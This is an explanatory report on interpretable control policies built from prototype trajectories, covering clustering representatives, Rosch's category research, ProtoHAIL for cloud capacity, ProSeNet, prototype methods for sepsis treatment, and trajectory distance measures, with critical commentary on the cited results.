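# Explaining learned control policies with prototype trajectories

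## What is a prototype of a control policy?

A control policy is a rule that chooses each action from the observations so far. The rule is often a neural network, and people learn little from reading the network's parameters, so researchers can explain the policy with examples instead. They collect many recordings of the task, sort them into a few classes of similar behaviour, and show people one real recording from each class, called a prototype. Researchers have tried this approach on cloud computing capacity, sepsis treatment, and simulated robots and games.

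### Policies and where they come from

Heating a house is a control task. Every ten minutes, a person or device has to choose a heater setting. The *state* is the situation at that moment, described by the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the hour, and whether anyone is home. The *action* is the heater setting, a number from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). A simple thermostat's policy is to run the heater at full power below 20 degrees and turn it off otherwise. A better policy also uses recent temperatures, because a room at 19 degrees needs different heating depending on whether it is warming or cooling.

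A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. Here a run is one day, so a trajectory contains 144 states and 144 actions. A *segment* is a stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory, such as the hour before breakfast.

Two common ways to train a neural network for this job are *behaviour cloning* and *reinforcement learning*. In behaviour cloning, an engineer first gathers *demonstrations*, which are trajectories from an expert or an existing system, such as a month of days on which a careful householder worked the dial. The engineer then adjusts the network until its setting in each recorded situation is close to the householder's. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The network tries out settings and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The reward might be minus the sum of the fuel cost and a penalty for each degree of discomfort.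 Training shifts the network towards settings that bring more reward over the whole day.

Both methods produce a long list of numerical weights. An engineer could read them all and still not know why the heater came on at four in the morning. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attributes this difficulty to nonlinearity. In a linear rule each input has a fixed weight, so each degree of frost always adds the same amount of heat. In a nonlinear network no single weight gives the effect of that degree, because it depends on the hour, whether the house is empty and all the other inputs.

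### Clusters and their representatives

Explaining a policy by examples requires a way to tell which trajectories are alike. Comparing two days setting by setting is clumsy, so most systems first compress each day into a shorter list of numbers, called the trajectory's *embedding*. The network that computes it is the *encoder*. A person could make a crude embedding by hand by recording how long the heater ran each day and when it first came on. Plotting these two numbers makes each day a point on a sheet of paper, with similar days close together. A trained encoder learns its own, larger set of numbers, and usually nobody can name what each one measures. Li and colleagues compressed each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers.

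*Clustering* divides such points into K groups whose members lie close to one another. Each group then needs a carefully chosen representative.

Take five days in one cluster, on which the heater ran for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours. (On the last day someone left a window open.) The *centroid* is the average, 30 divided by 5, which is 6 hours. The *medoid* is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) gives the formula for a cluster C:

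$$m(C) = \underset{x \in C}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{y \in C} d(x, y)$$

Here d is whatever measure of distance the analyst has picked, y runs through all the members of C, and the candidate x has to come from C itself. For the five days the sums come out like this:

| Candidate (hours) | One of the five days? | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 25 | 375 |
| 2 | yes | 22 | 330 |
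| 3 | yes | **21** | 295 |
| 4 | yes | 22 | 270 |
| 6 | no | 28 | **250** |
| 20 | yes | 70 | 1230 |

The medoid is the 3-hour day. The centroid does better only in the last column, because the mean minimises squared errors, as *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids* (2023) points out. Squaring gives the day with the open window a large influence on the centroid. If the heater had run for 15 hours that day instead of 20, the centroid would have dropped to 5 and the medoid would have stayed at 3.

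A centroid can fall anywhere in the space and matches a real case only by chance, whereas a medoid must be an actual data point. *K-Models* (2026), a study of clustering for antibody data, links this difference to the medoid's robustness against outliers. The mismatch between averages and real cases is worse for trajectories. Averaging a day with heating only in the morning and a day with heating only in the evening gives a day with weak heating at both times, which no one recorded. The medoid also requires only the distances between pairs, so it exists even for objects that have no sensible average.

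The literature uses "prototype" for both kinds of representative. Li and colleagues object that the word is overloaded, since they use it for something very close to a real training example, while elsewhere it can be a blend of several. This report uses two terms to avoid confusion. A *prototype vector* is a learned point in the embedding space that stands for a class of trajectories. A *prototype trajectory* is the real trajectory whose embedding is nearest to that point, and is the one shown to people.

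A prototype trajectory need not be the medoid. If a system used the centroid of the five days, 6 hours, as its prototype vector, the nearest real day would be the 4-hour one, not the 3-hour medoid. The system would then compute with 6 while people looked at 4. *Projection* removes this mismatch by replacing the vector with the embedding of its nearest real trajectory or segment.

### From furniture to neural networks

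The idea of a prototype comes from the psychology of categories. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. They readily agree, for instance, that a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. Much earlier thinking had treated everything that met a category's definition as an equal member.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied why people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as fruit, vehicles and clothing, for which Rosch already had typicality ratings. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. The members rated most typical had the attributes that were most common among the other members.

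This is close to the medoid. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch mentions a formal version due to Tversky, in which the prototype is the member with the highest summed similarity to all members of the category. Replacing the highest summed similarity with the lowest summed distance gives the formula above. Rosch cautions that Tversky's formula ignores how much an item differs from other categories, although the best examples in natural categories also tend to share little with neighbouring ones. The medoid also ignores this difference.

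Rosch's second warning also applies to policies. She called speaking of *the* prototype of a natural category "a convenient grammatical fiction", because the experiments show only that people judge some members to be better examples than others. Those judgments describe how a category is structured, but not how a mind sorts new things into it, which could be by comparing them with a best example, counting features or recalling many old cases. A typical case can summarise a set without playing any part in the process that produced the set.

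In *case-based reasoning*, the old cases do play that part. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the method as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what is known about it. In their first example, a patient reminds a physician of another seen two weeks earlier, and the physician draws on the earlier patient's diagnosis and treatment. They trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding. The first program they would count as a case-based reasoner is CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

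A large library of cases is no easier to survey than the data it came from. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) therefore combines case-based reasoning with clustering. Its statistical model finds the clusters, picks one real observation as the prototype of each, and marks the features that matter for that cluster. In a demonstration with cartoon faces, the faces in one cluster are green and square, and their eyes and mouths do not matter. Prototype displays often don't show which features matter, so a viewer who sees only a green square face with a frown cannot tell whether the frown is typical of the cluster or particular to that face.

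Li and colleagues built the comparison into a neural network. Their network encodes an image, computes the squared distance from its embedding to each of several prototype vectors, and turns weighted sums of those distances into a probability for each digit. With 15 prototypes, it classified 99.22% of the test images correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network they trained as a baseline, so the prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task.

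*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the design to sequences and adds a projection step so that every prototype is a real sequence. Its network, ProSeNet, classifies the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative and shows two stored examples as the explanation: "good food but worst service" (similarity 0.69) and "service is really slow" (0.30).

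A policy's actions affect its later inputs, unlike the labels from a classifier of reviews, where the label on one review has no effect on the next review. For example, a heater setting changes the temperature of the room, and so changes the next state the policy receives.

### What a prototype can stand for

A prototype may be a single state, a segment or a whole trajectory. A single state, such as six in the morning with the room at 16 degrees and the heater at full, shows what happens in moments like that one but not what led up to them. A segment can show a manoeuvre, such as the hour in which the room warms and the heater reduces its output. Only a whole trajectory shows when in the day the manoeuvres occur and how long the lulls last, but it also includes a lot of incidental detail. Ming and colleagues worried about such noise in complete sequences, so they let ProSeNet trim a prototype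 to a subsequence with only the key events, which, unlike a segment, may skip steps in between.

The trajectories can come from expert demonstrations or from the trained policy's own runs. Suppose the careful householder never let the room fall below 17 degrees. The cloned policy heats slightly too little, the room drifts down to 15, and the network has to choose a setting in a state that no demonstration contains. Prototypes drawn from the demonstrations may describe the householder's month perfectly, but they don't show what the policy does at 15 degrees. Prototypes drawn from the policy's own runs would include the cold room, but not what the householder used to do. Prototypes from one source explain the other only to the extent that the policy behaves like the expert, and someone has to check that separately.

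In *Risk-aware Adaptive Virtual CPU Oversubscription in Microsoft Cloud*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2024) use whole expert trajectories as prototypes for ProtoHAIL, a system that learns how much processor capacity to allot to virtual machines. They treat records of how much capacity users actually consumed as the expert behaviour to imitate.

### Built in or added afterwards

ProtoHAIL is a policy that uses distances to prototype vectors in calculating its action, an approach that follows Li and colleagues. The alternative is *post hoc* explanation, which explains an already trained policy without changing its training.

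Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, survey a post hoc design that they call a twin system. In one of their examples, a network predicts house prices and a separate case-based program holds the same data. The program takes from the network an estimate of how much each feature counts, then uses it to find similar houses with known prices, which serve as the explanation for the network's prediction. Out of 1,102 search results, they found 34 papers with a true twin of this kind. Any network can have a twin, but Keane and Kenny acknowledge that the feature weights taken from the network have to match what it really computes.

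The degree of that match is an explanation's *faithfulness*. Li and colleagues argue that post hoc methods can easily yield several convincing but conflicting explanations of one decision, none of them correct. Tucker and Shah (2022), in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, likewise warn that explanations decoupled from a model's underlying logic may mislead. A built-in design has a better claim to faithfulness because the prototypes are part of the calculation. However, the whole calculation is still not readable, because the encoder that determines which trajectories count as close is an ordinary neural network.

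### Three claims in one display

People who look at prototype trajectories tend to believe that the prototypes represent the policy's classes of behaviour, that the policy uses them to choose actions, and that their shapes over time mean something. Wang and colleagues assert versions of all three for ProtoHAIL. They describe each prototype as representative of an "equivalence class" of expert trajectories, and they write that a new action can be "derived and explained by the closest prototype trajectories". From the hourly patterns in their three prototypes, they identify one group of services as email and office work, one as social media and games, and one as background services with no daily rhythm.

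Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a display for the heated house might show three prototypes that look like a workday, a weekend and a holiday away. A different encoder or K might have grouped the same days by weather. Even if the classes are sound, the policy might set the heater almost entirely by the outdoor temperature, whichever class the day belongs to. And the workday prototype might have a dip at three in the afternoon only because someone had the oven on that day.

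## How does a policy learn prototypes and use them to act?

ProtoHAIL learns its prototype vectors together with the rest of its policy, which sets the processor capacity of each *virtual machine* on Microsoft's cloud. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that a customer uses like a separate computer.

### The capacity problem

Customers usually request more capacity than they use. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025), the successor to ProtoHAIL, gives the example of a server with 60 physical cores. Three virtual machines each request 16 virtual cores, and each virtual core takes up 1.2 physical ones, so the requests fill 57.6 physical cores and leave no room for a fourth machine. But the three machines rarely use more than 6, 12 and 8 virtual cores, or about 32 physical cores in total, which leaves about 28 idle.

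A provider can *oversubscribe* the server by allotting each machine less capacity than it requested, which makes room for more machines. ProtoHAIL's action is the ratio of allotted to requested capacity, a number from 0 to 1. At a ratio of 0.5, a machine that requested 16 cores gets 8. Lower ratios free more cores, but if several machines become busy at once, the server overloads and every machine on it slows down.

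Wang and colleagues treat actual CPU usage as the expert's action, since no engineer recorded ideal ratios for the system to copy. If a service used 40% of its requested capacity at three in the afternoon, the expert's action for that hour is 0.4. Nobody could have known this number when the capacity had to be set, so imitating the expert means forecasting usage from the history so far. They argue that ordinary supervised forecasting is not enough, because it ignores how users and the cloud affect each other. However, the version they tested uses behaviour cloning, which is also supervised learning from past records and ignores the same interaction.

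### From a history to an action

At step t, the encoder f takes all the earlier states and actions, plus the current state. A state includes past CPU usage, server capacity, and the CPU, memory and network capacity that users requested. The encoder can be any network that processes sequences, such as an LSTM, which goes through the steps in order and updates a running summary. The encoder outputs the embedding h, a list of m numbers.

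The network also stores K prototype vectors, p₁ to p_K, each with m numbers. It scores the similarity between h and each of them as the negative of their squared distance:

$$\text{sim}(h, p_k) = -\lVert h - p_k \rVert_2^2$$

Two identical points score 0, and the score falls without limit as they move apart. A linear layer multiplies each score by a learned weight b_k and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, σ, then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

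$$a_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k \, \text{sim}(h, p_k)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current history lies at (1, 1), and three prototype vectors lie at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 3). The squared distances are then 1, 4 and 5, and the scores are −1, −4 and −5. With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, the sum is −0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.8. The sigmoid turns this into 0.69, so a machine that requested 16 cores gets 11. All K distances enter the sum, and here the prototype at (3, 1) changes it more than the nearest one, at (1, 0), does.

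### What each loss prevents

Training adjusts the encoder, the prototype vectors and the linear layer together by minimising a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = w_1 L_{rep} + w_2 L_{div} + w_3 L_{int} + w_4 L_{IM}$$

The *representation loss* keeps trajectories close to their prototypes:

$$L_{rep} = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_K}{K}, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{\tau \in D_k}\lVert f(\tau) - p_k\rVert_2^2$$

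Here D_k is the set of trajectories that p_k represents, |D_k| is the size of that set, and R_k is the average squared distance of its trajectories from p_k. Without this loss, the encoder could spread trajectories evenly through the space, and a prototype would not represent any distinct group. The formula averages within each cluster before averaging across clusters, so a cluster of 2 trajectories counts as much as a cluster of 200.

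The *diversity loss* pushes the prototype vectors apart:

$$L_{div} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert_2^2$$

One loss term pushes the prototype vectors apart so that no two settle in the same place and show people the same kind of trajectory twice. This term has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing however far apart the vectors already are. The representation loss counteracts it, but if the clusters are tight enough, the network can still reduce the total loss just by enlarging the whole embedding space.

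The *interpretability loss* ties each vector to a real trajectory:

$$L_{int} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert p_k - f(\tau^{E,k})\rVert_2^2, \qquad \tau^{E,k} = \underset{\tau^E \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min}\,\lVert p_k - f(\tau^E)\rVert_2^2$$

To find the prototype trajectory τ^{E,k}, the program encodes every trajectory in the expert set 𝒯 and picks the one whose embedding is closest to p_k. The loss stops p_k from drifting into an empty part of the space, where even the closest real trajectory would be a poor match. This narrows the gap between the vector that the policy uses and the trajectory that people see, but doesn't necessarily close it.

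The *imitation loss* trains the policy to repeat the expert's actions. For behaviour cloning it is

$$L_{IM} = -\sum_{\tau^E \in \mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{(s^E,\,a^E) \in \tau^E} \pi^E(a^E \mid \tau^E_t)\,\log \pi(a^E \mid \tau^E_t, \mathcal{P})$$

where π^E is the expert's policy, π is the learned one and 𝒫 is the set of prototype vectors. (Wang and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but minimisation needs it.) The loss falls as the learned policy gives the recorded actions more probability. Without it, the network could form neat clusters that were useless for choosing actions. Wang and colleagues also describe an adversarial version that compares the overall distributions of the policy's and the expert's behaviour, but their experiments use behaviour cloning.

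They chose the weights by grid search, trying every combination from a list of values. The imitation loss has a weight of 1.0, the representation loss 0.8, and the diversity and interpretability losses 0.1 each. The loss that ties prototypes to real trajectories has a tenth of the weight of the imitation loss.

People can intervene during training. The program asks an expert about prototypes and actions that look uncertain. The expert's votes increase or reduce the matching losses, and the expert can also merge or split prototypes. The cloud experiments needed about six such queries.

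### Two tasks and their data

The cloud data cover two weeks of CPU, memory and network usage by 30 randomly chosen services that Microsoft runs on its internal cloud. Wang and colleagues kept each hour's peak CPU usage, which makes the targets conservative. After the policy sets the allotments, a simplified simulator places each virtual machine on the server where it leaves the least spare room, which is called a best-fit rule.

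They measure risk by the share of *hot nodes*, servers with CPU usage above 85%, and benefit by the *remaining cores*, the capacity left for more virtual machines.

The second task is airline overbooking. Airlines sell more tickets than a plane has seats because some passengers won't turn up, and they pay compensation when too many do. Wang and colleagues used quarterly reports on 32 airlines from the US Department of Transportation, covering 1998 to 2021. The reports give the numbers of passengers who boarded and who lost their seats, but not the overbooking rates or the demand for tickets. Wang and colleagues therefore drew overbooking rates at random from 3% to 5% and assumed a no-show rate that falls over the years. They calculated demand by adding the assumed no-shows to the reported passengers, then trained a set of decision trees on the resulting data as a simulator.

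The expert's overbooking rate is thus drawn at random from a plausible range rather than chosen by an airline. This makes the airline results weaker evidence than the cloud results, which at least start from recorded usage. The airline action is also defined oddly. Wang and colleagues multiply the number of seats by a number between 0 and 1 to get the tickets sold, so the policy could never overbook a flight. The later ProtoRAIL slides give a more sensible version, in which each passenger counts as less than one seat.

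### Results in the simulators

Wang and colleagues compared ProtoHAIL with six other methods. Grid search finds one fixed ratio for all situations, and the moving average sets the next ratio to the average of past usage. DDPG is a reinforcement learning method. The other three, plain behaviour cloning, GAIL and DAgger, learn by imitation. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the policy from the expert, and trains the policy to be classified as the expert. In this comparison, DAgger received human guidance on 20 steps, about a sixth of an average trajectory.

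| Method | Hot nodes | Remaining cores | Airline compensation (millions) | Airline profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 0% | 7,450 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average | 1.39% | 7,628 | 0.96 | 6.79 |
| DDPG | 1.47% | 5,030 | 12.37 | 2.35 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.19% | 7,870 | 1.47 | 7.21 |
| GAIL | 1.20% | 6,980 | 2.74 | 4.56 |
| DAgger | 0.96% | 7,938 | 0.47 | 6.95 |
| ProtoHAIL without feedback | 0% | 8,153 | 0.31 | 8.79 |
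| ProtoHAIL with feedback | 0% | 8,161 | 0.14 | 13.65 |

In the cloud task, grid search is the fairest comparison for ProtoHAIL, because both avoided hot nodes entirely. Without human feedback, ProtoHAIL left 703 more cores free than grid search, a gain of 9%, and feedback added only 8 more. In the airline task, feedback raised ProtoHAIL's profit by 55% and more than halved compensation. Grid search paid no compensation, although Wang and colleagues write that ProtoHAIL had the lowest risk and the highest benefit in both tasks. Grid search also made no extra profit, as if it had not overbooked.

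Wang and colleagues ran five random seeds and report p-values below 0.05 in every Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. If each seed supplied one pair, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, for a one-sided test and 0.0625 for a two-sided one, so the reported p-values would require a one-sided test and a better result for ProtoHAIL on every seed.

ProtoHAIL's gain over behaviour cloning may not come from its prototypes, because it also has an encoder that reads the whole history. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version that keeps this encoder but removes the prototypes.

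They also ran a pressure test, because services seldom peak together and hot nodes are rare in realistic data. For this test, they set the usage threshold for a hot server far below its real value. Under ProtoHAIL, 86.25% of servers were then hot and 34 cores remained, compared with 90.74% and 23 cores under DAgger, and 92.61% and 28 cores under behaviour cloning. ProtoHAIL still did best, but no provider could use a policy that left more than four-fifths of its servers hot. Lowering the threshold also doesn't make any service busier, so the test is weak evidence of how the policies would handle a real surge in demand.

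All of these results come from simulators. Wang and colleagues later deployed ProtoRAIL for some of Microsoft's internal clients and also tested it on replayed CPU usage. They report that it cut risk by a factor of at least 90 and saved about 7% to 10% of stranded resources. In May 2025 they were running pilot studies on all internal virtual machines and had not yet fully deployed it.

ProtoRAIL also calculates its action differently, using a separate policy for each prototype. It averages the policies' outputs, giving more weight to prototypes that are more similar to the current history. If three policies output ratios of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the action is 0.57. A person can see what each prototype contributed, which is harder with ProtoHAIL's weighted distances.

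### ProSeNet and the projection step

ProtoHAIL closely follows ProSeNet, the sequence classifier from 2019. ProSeNet also has an encoder, a layer of prototype vectors and a linear layer, but Ming and colleagues convert each squared distance d² into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$a_i = e^{-d_i^2}$$

For the squared distances of 1, 4 and 5 in the earlier example, the similarities are 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01, so distant prototypes have almost no effect. Ming and colleagues also forbid negative weights in the linear layer, so similarity to a prototype can only count in favour of a class, and they penalise large weights so that each prototype supports few classes. Wang and colleagues return to the plain squared distance used in Li and colleagues' image classifier and describe no such limits on the weights.

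ProSeNet's diversity loss also differs from ProtoHAIL's. For each pair of vectors it is

$$\max\big(0,\; d_{min} - \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert_2\big)^2$$

where d_min is 1 or 2. Once two vectors are that far apart, the loss is zero and stops pushing them.

Li and colleagues made their prototype vectors visible with a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into an image. A decoder for sequences might produce meaningless ones, so Ming and colleagues replaced it with projection:

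$$p_i \leftarrow \underset{e \in r(X)}{\arg\min}\,\lVert e - p_i\rVert_2$$

Here r(X) is the set of embeddings of the training sequences. Every four passes through the training data, the program moves each prototype vector onto the nearest of these embeddings. Ordinary training then shifts the vectors away until the next projection. ProSeNet also has a loss like ProtoHAIL's interpretability loss, which keeps the vectors near real sequences so that each projection moves them only a short distance. Wang and colleagues describe the loss but no projection step.

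ProSeNet trims prototypes to their key events during this step. A sequence of T events has 2^T possible subsequences, too many to check, so it deletes one event at a time and keeps the three best candidates after each round. On protein data, trimming cut the average prototype from 274.5 amino acids to 130.7 with no significant change in accuracy.

Using prototypes lowered ProSeNet's accuracy only slightly. It assigned 97.0% of proteins to the right family, compared with 97.4% for a bidirectional LSTM. In classifying heartbeats, ProSeNet was 97.7% accurate and the LSTM 98.0%. However, these are classification tasks, and the network always reads a complete sequence.

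### Prototypes for parts of a run

A long run often includes several kinds of behaviour. NEC's patent *Interpretable imitation learning via prototypical option discovery for decision making*, based on applications from 2020, therefore gives prototypes to *options*, which are skills that last for several steps. An option has a rule for when it can start, a rule for when it ends and a policy for the actions in between. NEC adds a real segment of expert behaviour to each option as its prototype. In the heated house, one option might warm the rooms before breakfast and another might hold the temperature overnight.

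The method first clones the expert with a network that also estimates which states matter most. It groups the important states into clusters, and each cluster gives the starting states for one option. A high-level policy then chooses between options, and its choices divide the trajectories into segments of varying length. An LSTM embeds the segments, and the segment whose embedding is nearest to an option's prototype vector becomes that option's example. A policy shared by all options selects each action using the current state and the embedding of the chosen option.

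Wang and colleagues wrote in the ProtoHAIL paper that they knew of no earlier imitation learning based on prototype theory, but NEC's patent describes such a method and also starts from Rosch's work. The two are probably directly linked. The ProtoHAIL paper sometimes calls its prototypes "prototypical options", and its first author, Lu Wang, worked with NEC researchers on a related system for hospitals.

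That system builds on work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Interpretable Skill Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes through Imitation*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate doctors' choices of intravenous fluid doses. They used hourly records of 11,419 intensive-care patients, with 43 measurements and other details in each state. They cut the records into four-step segments because segments of this length showed the clearest patterns in the doctors' actions.

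At each step, the encoder turns the latest four states into an embedding of 48 numbers and compares it with 25 prototype vectors. The similarities become weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to mix the prototype vectors into a *skill embedding* o:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2}}, \qquad o = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

With the vectors from the earlier example, the weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded), and the skill embedding is about (1.08, 0.10). The history was at (1, 1), so the mixture has replaced it with a point close to the first prototype. The policy receives this point and the patient's current state, and outputs the dose. The current state therefore also reaches the policy without passing through the prototypes.

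Jiang and colleagues scored the policy only on the records of patients who survived. The Jaccard score measures the overlap between the policy's treatments and the doctors'. The AUC scores measure how well the policy ranks the treatments doctors chose above the others, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACIL is a version of GAIL that also learns from patients who died.

| Method | Jaccard | AUC (pooled) | AUC (averaged over classes) |
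|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Skill Learning without prototypes | 0.5497 | 0.8092 | 0.7875 |
| Interpretable Skill Learning | 0.5487 | 0.8048 | 0.7837 |
| ACIL | 0.5302 | 0.7874 | 0.7645 |
| GAIL | 0.5286 | 0.7855 | 0.7621 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.5228 | 0.7848 | 0.7617 |

The version without prototypes passes the segment's embedding straight to the policy, and it has the best scores. The improvement over behaviour cloning must therefore come from the rest of the design, most likely from using four steps as input instead of one. Adding prototypes made the policy slightly worse but gave doctors examples they can inspect. The ProtoHAIL experiments don't test a version without prototypes, so ProtoHAIL's advantage over behaviour cloning could also come from other parts of its design.

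Jiang and colleagues project the prototype vectors only once, after training. This is risky because the policy was trained with the vectors in their old positions. The loss that holds the vectors close to real segments keeps the move small. When they removed this loss, the Jaccard score fell to 0.4870, below that of plain behaviour cloning. Removing either of the other two prototype losses lowered the score much less.

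*FedSkill* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method for hospitals that cannot share patient records. A central server combines the networks the hospitals have trained and uses clustering to match similar prototype vectors. Each hospital has its own prototypes and links them to segments from its own patients, so its doctors see cases from their own data.

All these systems train the prototypes and the policy together. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOKI, which finds the skills before training any policies. LOKI uses robot demonstrations with labels for the overall task but not for its parts. It replaces the embedding of each step with the nearest vector from a learned list, and makes a first set of cuts where the match to those vectors changes sharply. It makes finer cuts where a second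 network's prediction error jumps, then clusters the pieces and joins neighbours that fall into the same cluster. It then trains policies to carry out the skills and learns a rule for when to switch between them. LOKI also forces every demonstration of a task into the same order of skills, so its labels don't show when a demonstration used a different order.

### Unfinished runs and finished prototypes

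Because a policy has to act before its run is over, ProtoHAIL's encoder reads only the history up to step t. Each prototype vector represents a complete expert trajectory, so the distance between the encoded history and a prototype compares an unfinished run with a finished one.

This can go wrong in the heated house. Suppose the embedding is the number of hours the heater has run. The heater runs for 6 hours over a full workday, and for 1 hour over a full day when the family is away on holiday, to stop the pipes from freezing. By seven on a workday morning, it has also run for 1 hour. The morning therefore matches the holiday prototype exactly, even though the family is at breakfast, and it is far from the workday prototype only because the day has just begun.

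A trained encoder could learn to place an unfinished workday near the complete one. The imitation loss encourages this if it helps the policy choose better actions, but none of ProtoHAIL's losses requires the start of a trajectory to be encoded near the same prototype as the whole trajectory. The prototype trajectory also shows how the expert's run continued, and people may mistake that for a forecast of the current run.

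Interpretable Skill Learning mostly avoids the problem by comparing the latest four steps with four-step segments. Its encoder therefore receives no information about earlier steps, except what the current state records about past treatment.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) keeps the full history and truncates the prototypes instead. Each prototype is a real sepsis patient's history from admission up to a marked time. Prototype 3, for example, ends at time 5 of one patient's record. The model compares each prototype with the current patient's history. Both end when doctors have to choose a treatment, but they can differ in length.

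During training, the program regularly projects each prototype vector onto the nearest embedding of a patient history. It considers every patient's history up to each recorded step, so a patient with 15 steps supplies 15 candidates. The same patient could supply one prototype from an early stage and another from a later crisis. Searching these partial histories takes longer than searching only complete trajectories, but it also selects the moment at which the case is a useful comparison.

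The model then uses ProSeNet's similarity and a linear layer to estimate how likely doctors are to choose each of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The layer's weights can be positive or negative, so similarity to a prototype can raise or lower a treatment's estimated probability. When the trained model makes a prediction, it keeps only the q highest similarities and sets the rest to zero. With ten prototypes and q = 2, an explanation involves two past patients.

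With these settings, the model predicted the doctors' choice 57% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary recurrent network and 38% for logistic regression. Matsson and Johansson want to use the model's predicted probabilities to estimate how well a different treatment policy would have worked. That calculation multiplies the probabilities over all the steps of a patient's stay, so small errors can build up. They measured this effect in a sepsis simulator where outcomes are worth −1 or 1, using a simpler model that reads only the latest state and treatment. For 15-step trajectories, its estimates of a policy's value were off by 0.46 on average with ten prototypes and q = 2, compared with 0.40 for a similar network without prototypes.

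## What makes two trajectories alike?

Sorting trajectories into classes requires a measure of distance, and the choice of measure limits what the classes can mean. Suppose an engineer has heater recordings from several households. If the measure compares heater settings hour by hour, one class might contain all the days with heating before breakfast. If it compares how households react to the cold, one class might contain all the days when households followed the same thrifty rule, including a January day with 12 hours of heating and an April day with one. Both ways of sorting are legitimate, but only classes based on reactions describe policies.

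### Matching by the clock or by the order of events

The simplest measure compares two trajectories at each step and averages the differences. Jäger and Wolf (2025), in *More sophisticated is not always better*, use this formula for trajectories P and Q with T steps and M recorded quantities per step:

$$d_E(P,Q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{t,m}-q_{t,m})^2}$$

This *Euclidean distance* compares two trajectories at the same time of day, so it needs trajectories of equal length and penalises any difference in timing. It also depends on the units. If each step records the outdoor temperature and the heater setting, a gap of 5 degrees outweighs the largest possible gap in settings, which is 1, and the clusters mostly reflect the weather. Rescaling the quantities removes the effect of the units, but the weather still counts as much as the householder's decisions.

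*Dynamic time warping* lets one trajectory stretch or pause to fit the other. It fills in a grid, with a cell for each pairing of step t in P with step u in Q:

$$D(t,u) = \lVert p_t - q_u\rVert^2 + \min\{D(t-1,u-1),\; D(t-1,u),\; D(t,u-1)\}$$

Each cell holds the squared difference between its two steps plus the smallest total of any route leading to it. A route starts by pairing the two first steps, ends by pairing the two last steps, and never goes back in time. The value in the last cell is the distance between the trajectories.

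The *Wasserstein distance*, in the one-dimensional form that Jäger and Wolf use, ignores the order of the values in a trajectory. For two trajectories of equal length, it sorts the values in each from lowest to highest and averages the differences between the sorted lists.

The three measures can disagree even about very simple days. Divide a day into six blocks of four hours, and let the heater run in the second and third blocks of a reference day, giving the settings 0 1 1 0 0 0. The distances to three other days are as follows (the columns have different scales):

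| Other day | Settings | Euclidean | Time warping | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same heating, later | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the heating | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| No heating | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 |

Under Euclidean distance, a day with no heating is closer to the reference day than a day with the same heating two blocks later is. Time warping ignores the delay, but it also ignores duration, so one block of heating counts the same as two. The Wasserstein distance reflects the amount of heating, but it can't distinguish a heater that switches on and off all day from one that runs for half the day and then stops.

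Sometimes a comparison should ignore speed. Solano-Carrillo and Stoppe (2023), in *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation*, train a policy to imitate typical paths and use the results to detect unusual ship movements. They count a representative trajectory as learned when the policy's run is within a small time-warping distance of at least one reference path held out of training. This works for comparing shapes, but if the states contain only positions, a ship that follows a normal route and stops for hours halfway could still pass as normal.

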